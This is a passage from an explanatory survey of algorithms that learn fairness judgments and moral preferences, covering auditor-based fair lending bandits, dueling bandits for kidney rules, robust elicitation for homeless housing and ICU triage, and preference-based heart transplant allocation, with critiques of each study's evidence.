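| 2 | 55% | 45% | $765 | $15 | No |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | $795 | −$15 | Yes |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | $780 | $0 | No |

The total regret is −$45. The lender did better than the best fair rule, but only by treating P unfairly on two days out of four. Low regret therefore doesn't show that the lender was fair, so researchers also count fairness violations.

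The goal is for both totals to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average per round falls towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to √T, then 100 times as many rounds produce only 10 times as much regret. If it grows in proportion to log T, going from 100 rounds to 10,000 only doubles it.

### A regulator who reports every unfair pair

Gillen and colleagues model the lender's problem as a linear contextual bandit. "Bandit" refers to slot machines, where a gambler who plays one machine doesn't find out what the others would have paid. "Contextual" means that the lender sees each applicant's features before deciding, and "linear" means that an applicant's expected repayment is a weighted sum of those features. The lender doesn't know the weights. It knows that the regulator's metric is a Mahalanobis distance, but not which one.

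In each round, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Estimate how likely each applicant is to repay, using the most optimistic figure that past loans allow. This gives applicants a better chance when the lender knows little about people like them.
2. Guess the distance between every two applicants.
3. Find the probabilities with the highest expected repayment for which no gap is larger than the guessed distance.
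4. Pick an applicant at random using those probabilities, and see whether that person repays.
5. Ask the regulator for every pair whose gap was too large. For those pairs, the guessed distance was too high. If a gap was as large as the guess allowed and the regulator didn't object, the guess was not too high.

In the example, the objection on day 1 shows that P and Q are less than 0.5 apart, and the regulator's silence on day 2 shows that they are at least 0.1 apart. By day 4, the lender knows that the distance is between 0.2 and 0.3.

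Most applicants are new, so the lender also has to apply what it learned about P and Q to people the regulator has never seen. The Mahalanobis assumption makes this possible. With d features, the squared distance is a linear function of the d² numbers in the matrix M, so each answer gives some information about every other distance.

The guesses have to serve two purposes that conflict. To learn the metric quickly, the lender should guess near the middle of the distances that are still possible, so that any mistake rules out many of them. To earn the most, it should assume the largest distances still possible, but an objection to such an extreme guess may rule out very little. Gillen and colleagues prove that their algorithm can keep both kinds of mistake low. If k people apply in each round, the number of pairs with a gap more than ε too large is at most of order

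k²d² log(d/ε),

however many rounds there are. Regret is of order √T, and keeping it that low requires a value of ε so small that the bound on violations grows with log T. The comparison is with a lender that knows the repayment weights and the regulator's metric from the start and never breaks the fairness rule. These results hold for any sequence of applicants, even one that an adversary chose to cause trouble.

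The √T comes from learning who repays. When the lender already knows the repayment weights, regret also grows only logarithmically. So if the metric has the assumed form, learning it adds little to regret in the long run. It may add more in the short run, because with ten applicants per round and ten features, k²d² is already 10,000 before multiplying by the logarithm and an unspecified constant.

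### Turning an objection into training data

A regulator may not have time to find every unfair pair, and their sense of who is alike may not follow any simple formula. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) requires neither. The regulator acts as an auditor who names one unfair pair per round, or none if every difference in treatment is acceptable. The auditor's measure of how different two people are only has to be symmetric and never negative.

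The method turns each objection into made-up loan records and gives them to an ordinary learning algorithm that has no concept of fairness. Suppose the lender's current rule gives A3 a 90% chance of a loan and A4 a 40% chance, and the auditor flags the pair. Both applicants would in fact repay. The method then works as follows:

1. Record the true outcomes of everyone in the round, including A3 and A4.
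2. Add C copies of A3, the applicant with the higher chance, with the false label "would default".
3. Add C copies of A4 with the label "would repay".
4. Give the real and added records to the ordinary algorithm, which updates its rule to reduce its errors.
5. Use the new rule in the next round.

The cost of a record is the chance that the rule makes the wrong decision about it. With C = 10, the costs for three possible rules are:

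| Chances for A3 and A4 | Cost of the 2 real records | Cost of the 20 added records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 40% | 0.7 | 15 | 15.7 |
| 40% and 40% | 1.2 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 |

The added records always contribute a penalty of C × (1 + gap), where the gap is A3's chance minus A4's. Narrowing the gap reduces this penalty equally whether A3's chance falls or A4's rises, so the better option depends on the real records. Here it is better to raise A4's chance, because both applicants would repay.

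C has to be large enough that a rule can't lower its total loss by being unfair. With k applicants in a round, an unfair rule can avoid at most k errors. Bechavod and colleagues set C to at least (k + 1)/ε, where ε is the margin between the smallest gap the auditor reports and the stricter limit that the comparison rules must meet. Any reported violation then adds at least k + 1 more to the loss than it would under a fair rule, which outweighs the errors the unfair rule avoided. With ten applicants and a margin of 0.1, one objection adds 220 made-up records to the ten real ones.

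Regret and the number of rounds with a violation are both of order √T. For the simplest version of the method, which keeps a separate weight for each of N candidate rules, the limit on each is

(C + k)√(T ln N).

With 1,000 candidate rules, and the same margin and ten applicants per round as before, this limit is larger than T until about round 100,000, when the lender has judged about a million applicants. Until then, the guarantee does not rule out a violation in every round, though the algorithm may do much better than the proof guarantees.

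Bechavod and colleagues also prove a result about future applicants, assuming that applicants are random draws from a fixed population. For each person, they average the chances given by all the rules used so far. The share of random pairs of people that this average treats too differently shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the share takes 16 times as many rounds.

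### Accuracy compared with fair rules only

The comparison class in this work is the set of rules, including random mixtures of the candidate rules, that would have treated every pair acceptably in every round. It always contains at least one rule, because giving everyone the same chance treats every pair acceptably.

With a strict auditor, the class may contain little besides rules that give everyone the same chance. In the original example, five of the ten loan applicants would repay. If the auditor thought all ten were alike, only such rules would be fair, and each would make five errors on average. The lender's original decisions made two, so an algorithm could have no regret while making more than twice as many errors as the lender did. Regret therefore does not measure how much accuracy the lender gives up to satisfy the auditor. The lender may not even be able to work this out afterwards.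 *Monotone Individual Fairness* points out that the auditor comments only on the rules the lender used, so the lender may never learn which others were fair.

Negative regret also complicates the proof. An algorithm can change its rule every round, while the comparison rule is fixed and has to be fair to everyone who ever applies. The algorithm may therefore use a rule that is fair to today's applicants but would have been unfair to yesterday's, and make fewer errors than any rule in the comparison class. That advantage can offset the penalties for violations in other rounds, so a low total cost no longer proves that violations are rare. Bechavod and colleagues overlooked this in an earlier version of their paper. In the corrected version, they assume that the advantage is never large enough to matter, and argue that this is plausible when each round's applicants resemble those in other rounds.

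### Panels of auditors

*Monotone Individual Fairness* extends the approach to a panel of auditors. Their views can be combined by any method in which an extra objection can never cancel a violation, such as majority vote or a rule that lets one named member object on behalf of the whole panel.

Suppose five auditors consider P and Q to be 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 apart. As the gap in treatment widens, the auditors start to object in that order. A majority objects once the gap passes 0.2, which is when the middle auditor objects. If one objection is enough, the panel acts like the strictest auditor, and if the panel must be unanimous, it acts like the most lenient. Under every qualifying way of combining objections, the panel behaves on any given pair like one of its members, or like an imaginary auditor who always or never objects. That member may differ from pair to pair. Since the auditor's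 distances don't have to follow any formula, a method that works with a single auditor can also work with a panel.

Panels require more work from their members. A single auditor can name one unfair pair and stop. Under majority vote, each panellist has to report every objection, because if three panellists all object to the treatment of P and Q but each names a different pair, nobody will notice that they agree. With ten applicants, there are 45 pairs to consider.

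The paper also changes how the algorithm weighs fairness against accuracy. Bechavod and colleagues choose the penalty, C, before the lender knows how strict the auditors are. If it is too low, the algorithm may ignore the auditors, and if it is too high, the guarantee on regret gets worse. The newer method raises the penalty after objections and otherwise lets it decline. Because its proof allows for negative regret without assuming that the problem is small, its limit on violations is of order T^(3/4), higher than √T. However, according to *Monotone Individual Fairness*, the computationally efficient version of Bechavod and colleagues' method achieves only T^(7/9) for both regret and violations. The newer method can achieve T^(2/3) for both if the lender accepts more regret in exchange for fewer violations.

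Bechavod and colleagues also assume that the lender eventually learns whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it refused. *Monotone Individual Fairness* gives a second algorithm for lenders that observe repayment only for applicants they approved. Such a lender can't count all its errors, because it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. It can still learn about fairness from all applicants, because auditors can object without knowing who repaid.

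| What the lender learns each round | Regret | Fairness violations |
|---|---|---|
| Every unfair pair, and whether the one chosen applicant repaid (assumes a Mahalanobis distance) | √T | log T |
| One unfair pair, and whether each applicant would repay (assumes any accuracy advantage is small) | √T | √T |
| A panel's objection, and whether each applicant would repay | √T | T^(3/4) |
| A panel's objection, and whether approved applicants repaid | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) |

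The comparison class in the first row is a lender that already knows the metric and the repayment weights. In the other rows, it is the set of rules that the auditor or panel would have accepted in every round. With ten times as many rounds, √T grows by a factor of 3.2, T^(3/4) by 5.6 and T^(5/6) by 6.8.

### The missing trials

These three papers consist of proofs and involve no real auditors or deployed systems. The lender with its panel of experts in *Monotone Individual Fairness* is only an illustration.

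The auditors in the proofs are also more reliable than people are likely to be. They object only to gaps that exceed their limit, and they never miss one. They judge probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a loan against a 40% chance, whereas an auditor at a real bank might see only approvals and refusals. Bechavod and colleagues allow the auditor's standard to change between rounds, but the comparison rules must then satisfy every version of it.

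None of these methods protects people from unequal treatment across rounds. Someone who applies on Tuesday can have a much lower chance than an identical person had on Monday, and the auditor will have nothing to report. Gillen and colleagues chose this deliberately so that the algorithm could improve without being bound by choices it made before it knew anything about the metric. They also note that if the rule applied across rounds, no algorithm could guarantee both that average regret would shrink towards zero and that violations would become rare. The guarantees limit the total number of violations, but they don't protect the people who apply while the algorithm is still learning.

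### Dueling bandits

An auditor objects to particular decisions. People could instead compare whole options, such as two rules for allocating kidneys. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses two options to try and sees only which one a person prefers. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, describe the problem using a preference matrix, a table that gives the chance that a person prefers each option to each of the others. Here is an invented matrix for three kidney rules, each of which gives priority to one feature:

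| | Preferred to waiting time | Preferred to life years | Preferred to dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | – | 60% | 55% |
| Life years | 40% | – | 70% |
| Dependents | 45% | 30% | – |

A Condorcet winner is an option that people prefer to each of the others more than half the time, which in this table is the waiting-time rule. The winner's lead over another option is its chance of being preferred to that option minus 0.5. The regret of a comparison is the average of the winner's leads over the two options compared. For example, comparing the life-years and dependents rules has a regret of (0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075. Regret is zero only when the learner compares the winner with itself, which means it has stopped learning and settled on that rule.

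Now suppose that people prefer the waiting-time rule to the dependents rule only 45% of the time. Waiting time still beats life years, and life years still beats dependents, but dependents now beats waiting time. The preferences form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. The choice of rule then depends on how researchers define the best one:

- The Borda score is an option's average chance of being preferred to the others. The life-years rule has the highest score, at 55%, followed by waiting time at 52.5% and dependents at 42.5%.
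- A Copeland winner is an option that beats the largest number of others. Each rule beats one other, so all three tie.
- An algorithm that drops an option once it has clearly lost to another would probably drop the dependents rule first, because its loss to life years is the largest. It would then drop life years and keep waiting time, even though people prefer the dependents rule to that.

*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) defines regret against any fixed option, so the definition still works when preferences form a cycle. But in this example, a learner that always uses the same rule has regret against whichever rule beats it. To have no average regret against any of them, it has to keep choosing at random, with probability 4/7 for waiting time, 2/7 for dependents and 1/7 for life years. A hospital would probably find it hard to justify permanently choosing between ethical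 principles at random.

### Current bounds

When there is a Condorcet winner and preferences are stable, Saha and Gaillard prove that regret can be as low as order

log T × (1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃ + … + 1/Δ_K),

where K is the number of options and each Δ is the winner's lead over one of the others. No algorithm can do better, except by a constant factor. A close rival adds more regret than a distant one. Detecting a lead of Δ takes about 1/Δ² comparisons, each with a regret of about Δ, which makes 1/Δ in total. In the first kidney example, the leads of 0.10 and 0.05 contribute 10 and 20.

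One method runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks an option, a person says which of the two they prefer, and each copy learns only whether its own option won. If preferences shift unpredictably, the method has regret of order √(KT) against any fixed option, where K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. This bound also holds when preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

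These bounds grow with the number of options, so they are of little use when there are thousands of possible rules. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives a regret bound for cases where utility is linear in an option's features and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. With d features, the bound is of order d√T, which matches the lowest possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The model gives every option a single score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences.

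Earlier bounds of this kind multiplied d√T by a constant, κ, which reflects the most one-sided comparison possible, the kind that gives the least information. If scores range from −5 to 5, κ is over 22,000. The new algorithm picks two options that both seem good but whose difference in score is uncertain. As it learns, it compares options closer to the best, where either one is almost equally likely to be chosen and the answer is therefore informative. This removes κ from the main part of the bound, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons can be as efficient as observing scores directly.

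However, κ remains in a second term of order κd³. With five features and κ = 22,000, that term would be larger than the main one for about the first 300 billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, the algorithm had less regret than earlier ones in most comparisons, so the bound may be too pessimistic.

### Comparing allocation rules in use

A hospital deciding between two rules for allocating kidneys could use some of this theory. There is only one pair of rules to ask people about, so the only thing left to decide is when to stop asking. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, estimating the share of people who prefer one rule with 95% confidence takes about 740 independent answers to be within 5 percentage points, and about 46 to be within 20.

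Choosing pairs adaptively becomes useful with three or more rules, but it makes the results harder to interpret. In *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021) simulated experiments with three or five options, 5,000 times for each set of conditions. They compared a dueling bandit algorithm with random assignment that tried every pair equally often. The algorithm gave more participants the best option, but it needed more participants to detect real differences, and it led to false findings of a difference more often when all the options were equally good. A hospital using such an algorithm would expose fewer patients to an unpopular rule but have weaker evidence for its final choice. Saxena and colleagues had educational experiments in mind and, like Ben Yahmed and colleagues, did not test allocation rules in use.

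Allocation also differs from the usual applications of dueling bandits, such as web search, where one person can try both options. A hospital can't give the same kidney to two patients. It could show bystanders what each rule would do for the same patients and then apply one of them, but standard regret would count both rules as if the hospital had used them. A variant called weak regret counts only the better of the two, so it would understate the regret if the hospital applied the worse one. Both versions measure how far people prefer one rule to another, not how many patients die, so a popular rule could have zero regret even if it saves fewer lives.

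Most of the theory also assumes that each answer is independent of what happened in earlier rounds. But when a hospital allocates a kidney, it changes who is still waiting. After a year of the waiting-time rule, the patients who have waited longest may already have transplants, and people who supported that rule may reasonably want a different one.

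## Asking about the results of a policy instead of single cases

A choice between two patients does not show what happens to everyone else on the waiting list, so some researchers ask people to compare the results of whole policies, as Chen and colleagues did with their epidemic plans. A computer can then search for an allocation rule that produces the results people prefer.

### Means and ends

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which oversees American transplants, has a newer scheme that gives each patient a score equal to a weighted sum of attributes. The scheme already covers lungs and may extend to hearts. To help set the weights, the network invited anyone to take part in an exercise called the analytic hierarchy process. Participants saw pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance from the donor, and said which should matter more if all else were equal.

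*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that this confuses means with ends. Saving lives and giving disadvantaged patients a fair chance are ends, while the weight on distance is a means. To choose that weight sensibly, a participant would have to work out how it affects who gets a heart, how many hearts spoil on the way and who is still waiting a year later. Anagnostides and colleagues think people should judge the ends and leave that calculation to a computer. They make the same objection to asking people to choose between two patients, because the answer doesn't reflect the long-term effects of making that choice every time.

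John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm had drawn this distinction for kidney exchanges in *FutureMatch* (2015). In these exchanges, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Most exchanges planned swaps using only the patients and donors present that day, but the best plan for today can use up a donor whom a hard-to-match patient will need next month.

The effects of using an attribute to set priority are also hard to foresee because hospitals respond to the rules. In 2018, a new American rule gave higher priority to heart patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that supports the heart. The share of patients who had one before their transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that some hospitals chose the pump to move their patients up the queue. Someone may want patients with pumps to go first because they are usually sicker, but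 that rule may lead hospitals to give pumps to patients who are less sick.

The weight people give a factor also may not show why they care about it. In one survey about heart allocation, participants gave 13.9% of the total weight to whether a patient had previously donated an organ. They may have wanted to reward past donors or to encourage more people to donate. A policy designer would need to know which, because the second reason holds only if giving past donors priority leads more people to donate.

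Asking about results doesn't stop people from answering strategically. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that a hospital might favour measuring survival after one year or after five, depending on which makes it look better.

### What system-wide results can hide

People may object to how a policy achieves its results. Two policies could lead to the same number of deaths and the same transplant rates, even though only one turns patients away because of where they live. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* argues that hospitals should treat patients equally regardless of sex, ethnicity, wealth or location, and cites the ethicist Robert Veatch's proposal to rank such principles above good overall results. Researchers can test directly whether people share Veatch's view by asking about two patients who differ only in their address, but not by asking about a table of national results.

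Totals can also hide who bears the losses. Suppose one patient will probably die within a week and would gain eight years from a transplant, while another can safely wait for months and would gain nine. A policy that maximizes life years always picks the second patient. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes maximizing expected benefit, but never passing over someone at high risk of dying soon for a small or uncertain gain. Someone must decide how high that risk must be and how small the gain, and asking about individual patients is a natural way to find out what people think.

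Asking about single cases also has practical advantages. It doesn't require a simulation of the whole transplant system, and such a simulation may be wrong. It also lets doctors use their experience of patients, and Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge the argument that doctors notice signs of urgency that formulas miss. Freedman, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align With Human Values*, asked people to compare patient profiles and used the answers to set priorities in a simulated kidney exchange. These priorities significantly changed which kinds of patients the exchange favoured. The exact weights mattered little as long as they ranked the profiles in the same order, so answers about cases may be good enough when a rule needs only a ranking.

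Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking about results to set a policy's goals and about single cases to limit the means of reaching them.

### Guarding against the worst case

Describing a policy's results often takes a dozen or more numbers, and few people will answer enough questions to reveal a precise weight for each. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by trying only to recommend a good policy from a list. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the results, and they keep track of every set of weights that fits the person's answers. They recommend the policy whose worst case across those sets is best.

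The guarantee can take two forms. Worst-case utility is the lowest score a policy could have under any of the remaining weights. Maximum regret is the most by which it could fall short of the best policy on the list. Regret here is the shortfall of a single recommendation, and does not add up over many rounds as it does in online learning. In symbols, the minimax regret policy is the x that minimizes

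max over w of [max over x′ of u(x′; w) − u(x; w)],

where x′ is any policy on the list and w is any set of weights that fits the answers.

For example, suppose each of three housing policies gets points for its overall results and for its results in the worst-off group. A person's score for a policy is w × overall + (1 − w) × worst-off, and their answers so far show that w is between 0.4 and 0.8.

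| Policy | Overall | Worst-off group | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.8 | Worst-case utility | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Balanced | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Targeted | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The balanced policy has the highest worst-case utility, 6.4. The broad policy has the lowest maximum regret, 1.4 points, which is how far it would fall behind the targeted policy if w is 0.4. The balanced policy could fall 1.6 points behind the broad one if w is 0.8.

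The method chooses each question by assuming that the person will give the least helpful answer. Someone who prefers the broad policy to the balanced one has a w above 0.57, so the broad policy is certainly the best of the three. Someone who prefers the balanced policy has a w below 0.57, and recommending that policy would have a regret of at most 0.2. This question therefore reduces the maximum regret from 1.4 to 0.2 or less. Comparing the broad and targeted policies could leave a regret of 0.5, and comparing the balanced and targeted ones could leave 1.0.

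People's answers can be inconsistent, so Vayanos and colleagues let each answer contradict the person's weights slightly, with a limit on the total error across all questions. This allows for small mistakes on close comparisons, but a large mistake on an easy question could still exclude the right weights.

In tests with simulated people, the researchers measured worst-case utility on a scale from 0, the guarantee before any questions, to 1, the guarantee if the weights were known. After ten questions, the robust method reached 0.91 and random questions reached 0.54. This comparison favours the robust method, which is designed to maximize worst-case utility. When the recommended policies were ranked by the simulated people's true preferences, the robust method's average rank was 4.3, slightly worse than a rival method's 4.0. The robust method was better at avoiding very bad recommendations,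 with a worst rank that averaged 14 across the test problems, compared with 19 for the rival.

### Housing in Los Angeles

Vayanos and colleagues designed their method partly for the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority. At the time, more than 66,000 people in the area were homeless on any given night, and only 22,769 housing units had become available in the past year. The authority used a survey to score each person's vulnerability from 0 to 17. It recommended permanent housing with support services for people who scored 12 or more, short-term rental help for those who scored 7 or less, and either one for those in between. Black and white people received housing at equal rates, but black people returned to homelessness about twice as often. Officials agreed that the system didn't match their goals, but told the researchers they had trouble deciding how to balance those goals.

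The researchers generated 25 alternative policies. Each was a short decision tree that sorted people by their survey answers and characteristics, then gave everyone in the same group the same chance of each kind of help. They described each policy with 17 numbers. One was the expected number of people still housed after a year, and 14 measured fairness, mostly by comparing that outcome across racial, age and gender groups. The other two measured how complicated the tree was.

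Nobody had tried these policies, so the researchers estimated their results from the records of 22,165 single adults in 16 communities between 2015 and 2018. They first predicted whether each person would still be housed after each kind of help, then corrected the predictions using what happened to people who had received that help. The estimates assume that the records contain everything that influenced which help each person received. If case workers gave permanent housing to people who seemed especially likely to keep it, for reasons they didn't record, policies that relied on permanent housing would look better than they are. Vayanos and colleagues think this was rare but could not test whether it was.

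They then simulated 50 people choosing between the policies. When the answers were consistent, the robust method always found the person's favourite of the 25 policies within seven questions. When the answers were somewhat inconsistent, it recommended one of the person's top six. Seven yes-or-no answers have 128 possible combinations, which can be enough to choose from 25 policies, even though seven answers are too few to work out 17 weights.

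No official answered any questions, so the study doesn't show what the housing authority values. Three of the study's 17 attributes also describe the rule itself rather than its results: how many tests the tree contains, how many personal characteristics it uses and how many of those are protected ones such as race.

### Intensive care during the pandemic

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with online workers, in which 94 people preferred the policy based on robust questions and 61 preferred the one based on random questions. The policies ranked COVID-19 patients for intensive care beds by their age and how long they had waited. The researchers generated 25 policies at random and simulated each using British data from April to July 2020.

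For each policy, participants saw the total life years saved and the overall survival rate, and the survival rate and chance of getting a bed for each of six age groups. They answered ten robust questions and ten random ones, with three unrelated puzzles in between. About half the participants answered the random questions first. For the final comparison, the software used the same worst-case rule to recommend a policy from each set of answers, so only the questions differed.

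The researchers recruited 250 people and kept 193 after removing repeat attempts and people who seemed inattentive. Of these, 38 had no preference in the final comparison, in some cases because both sets of questions led to the same policy. The researchers report a 21% improvement, which is the robust method's lead of 33 people divided by the 155 who had a preference. A lead this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

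This is better evidence than a simulation, because the participants judged the recommendations themselves. But they may not have thought very carefully. The whole questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average, leaving less than 19 seconds for each comparison of two policies with 14 results apiece. Only about half the participants said they worked in healthcare, and 78% were under 40. The final question also compared only two policies, so either one might have been far from the participant's favourite.

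Johnston and colleagues found that 128 of the 193 participants gave a unique sequence of answers to the robust questions, and took this as a sign of diverse preferences. Random clicking would also produce many unique sequences, since ten questions with three possible answers each allow 59,049 sequences.

### Six goals for heart transplants

The housing and COVID-19 studies could recommend only policies that were already on a list. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, instead learned people's weights for six results of the American heart transplant system and then designed a policy to suit those weights. This is one of the questions they asked:

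| Result | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Average life years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year after joining the list | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% |
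| Average distance each heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles |

The screen also showed the rates as numbers of people. Option B meant 692 fewer deaths a year, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or say that it was too close to call. The options were hypothetical and did not have to be achievable by any real policy.

### Why the researchers assumed a linear utility

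Zilberstein and colleagues prove that no method can handle every possible preference efficiently, even if people always prefer more of a good result to less. Their proof uses options that do equally well on half the goals and get zero on the rest. There are 6 such options with four goals, 20 with six goals, and 184,756 with 20 goals.

Suppose two people each accept only some of these options, with no pattern to their choices. None of the options is at least as good as another on every goal, so learning that a person accepts one reveals nothing about the rest. Finding an option that both people accept can require almost as much information as checking the whole list. With d goals, the information needed in the worst case is at least of order 2^(cd) for some positive constant c, so it grows exponentially with the number of goals.

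Linear utilities are much easier to learn, because the minimum number of questions grows in proportion to d log(1/ε), where ε is the error allowed in the weights. But the proof doesn't show that people's preferences are linear, or that linear utility is the best simplification. The proof also matters little with only six goals, since a person could judge all 20 of its options.

### Cutting planes, then sieving

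The questions came in two phases. The first uses cutting planes, which extend the idea of halving a range to several weights at once:

1. Start with every set of six weights that are zero or more and add up to 1.
2. Find a central point among the weights that remain.
3. Ask about two options that would score equally at that point. Choose them so that they differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain.
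4. Discard the weights that contradict the answer by more than a small margin.
5. Repeat until the remaining weights are close together, or until the person has answered 30 questions.

This phase usually makes fast progress, but it can stall before the weights are precise enough. The second phase, called sieving, is slower but has a limit on the expected number of questions. The researchers rescale each result to run from 0 to 1 and use only options whose six squared results add up to 1. A person's favourite among these options has results in the same proportions as their weights, so finding it reveals the weights. For example, with two goals weighted 4 to 3, the favourite would be (0.8, 0.6).

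1. Spread millions of options evenly over the possible range, and discard those that can't be the favourite under the weights left by the first phase.
2. Pick a small random sample and ask the person to compare pairs until the whole sample is in order.
3. Use that order to discard other options without asking about them. For example, if the person prefers L to N, then any option that falls short of K by the same amounts as N falls short of L must be worse than K.
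4. Repeat until only a few options remain, then compare those directly.

Each round of sieving removes at least half the options on average. In simulations with six goals, sieving alone needed more than 100 questions for high precision, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. Combining the two methods took fewer questions than either alone. Random questioning did not reach the required precision within 250 questions.

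The guarantee that the weights will be within 0.05 of the true ones assumes answers without errors. When the researchers added large errors to the simulated answers, the combined method's weights could be off by up to about 0.35. A rival method that needed about as many questions had larger errors.

### The 26 respondents

Zilberstein and colleagues shared their survey with academic communities. Of the 26 people who finished, 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. The researchers excluded them, so the final weights leave out almost half of those who started. If some of them stopped because they disliked trading deaths against fairness, the results would underrepresent people with that view.

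Each respondent then answered ten random questions that the algorithm had not used for learning. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% after excluding the questions that people called too close. The paper also reports 93.6% accuracy on the remaining questions with a tolerance of 0.1, but this overstates the accuracy because it counts a wrong prediction as correct whenever the two options' scores are within 0.1. For someone with the group's average weights, option B in the table leads by only about 0.08, so either answer would count as correct despite the difference of 692 deaths a year.

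The researchers did not test a simple baseline, such as giving everyone equal weights, so it is hard to tell how much the 40 questions improved the predictions. They did test language models on the 13 respondents who had explained some of their choices in writing. The models read each person's earlier answers and explanations, then predicted the ten new answers:

| Language model | Answers and explanations only | With the learned weights as a guide |
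|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% |

The linear utility alone predicted 82.3% of the answers. A third approach, which used a language model only when the linear prediction was close, predicted at most 77.7%. This suggests that the explanations added little that these models could use. But the linear utility's lead over the best language model was only four of 130 questions, and none of the three language models was its developer's most capable. A stronger model might find patterns in the explanations that a weighted sum can't represent.

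### From weights to a policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 people's weights and used the averages to design a policy. They first calculated the best possible allocation for January to March 2019, using a program that was given all patient and heart arrivals in advance. They then trained a neural network to make similar choices without that information, and tested it in a simulation of April to December 2019. The table compares the network with the current American rule, a greedy rule that always picks the patient with the most predicted life years to gain, and the best allocation possible when all arrivals are known in advance.

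| Result | Weight | Current rule | Greedy rule | New policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
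| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Total score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the perfect-foresight score | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The weights depend on the range the researchers chose for each result. Life years ran from 5 to 22, for example, and survival from 50% to 100%. When the weights are adjusted for these ranges, the average respondent valued one extra life year per heart about as much as 4 percentage points of survival on the waiting list, or 540 fewer miles of travel per heart. Respondents' weights varied widely. The standard deviation of the weight on waiting-list survival was 0.20, compared with an average of 0.28.

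The new policy reached 0.95 of the perfect-foresight score, while the current rule reached 0.66. Both scores are measured with the elicited utility, which the current rule was never designed to maximize. The comparison therefore shows that the computer optimized the elicited utility well, but not that this utility captures what people want.

The ratios also depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 0.5 to every score would leave all the rankings and trade-offs unchanged but raise the current rule's ratio to 0.84. Measuring how much of the gap between the current rule and perfect foresight each policy closes avoids this problem. The new policy closes 84% of the gap, and the greedy rule, which doesn't use the respondents' weights, closes 77%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving hearts to patients with more predicted life years to gain. The elicited weights mainly raise transplant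 rates for the two disadvantaged groups, by 5.4 and 3.3 percentage points over the greedy rule.

Even the gain in life years is uncertain, because it comes from statistical predictions of how long each patient would live with and without a transplant. The greedy rule uses these predictions to pick patients, and the simulation uses them to measure the results. If the predictions are too optimistic about some patients, the rule will tend to pick those patients and appear to do better than it would in practice. The description of the simulation also doesn't mention hospitals refusing hearts, although Anagnostides and colleagues found that hospitals accept fewer than 1% of offers.

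One drawback of the new policy is that hearts travel 20% further on average than under the current rule. Surgeons have less than four hours to transplant a heart, so longer trips increase the risk of losing or damaging it. Respondents gave distance little weight, but they may not have known how much an extra hundred miles matters. Distance is arguably a means, since people care about it mainly because of its effects on costs and patients. Asking about it therefore brings back the problem the method is meant to avoid.

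Researchers could check this directly by showing people the last four columns of results, without saying which policy produced them, and asking which they prefer. Johnston and colleagues ended their experiment with a similar question, but Zilberstein and colleagues did not ask their respondents to judge the policy designed from their answers.

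## Whether moral preferences stay the same over time

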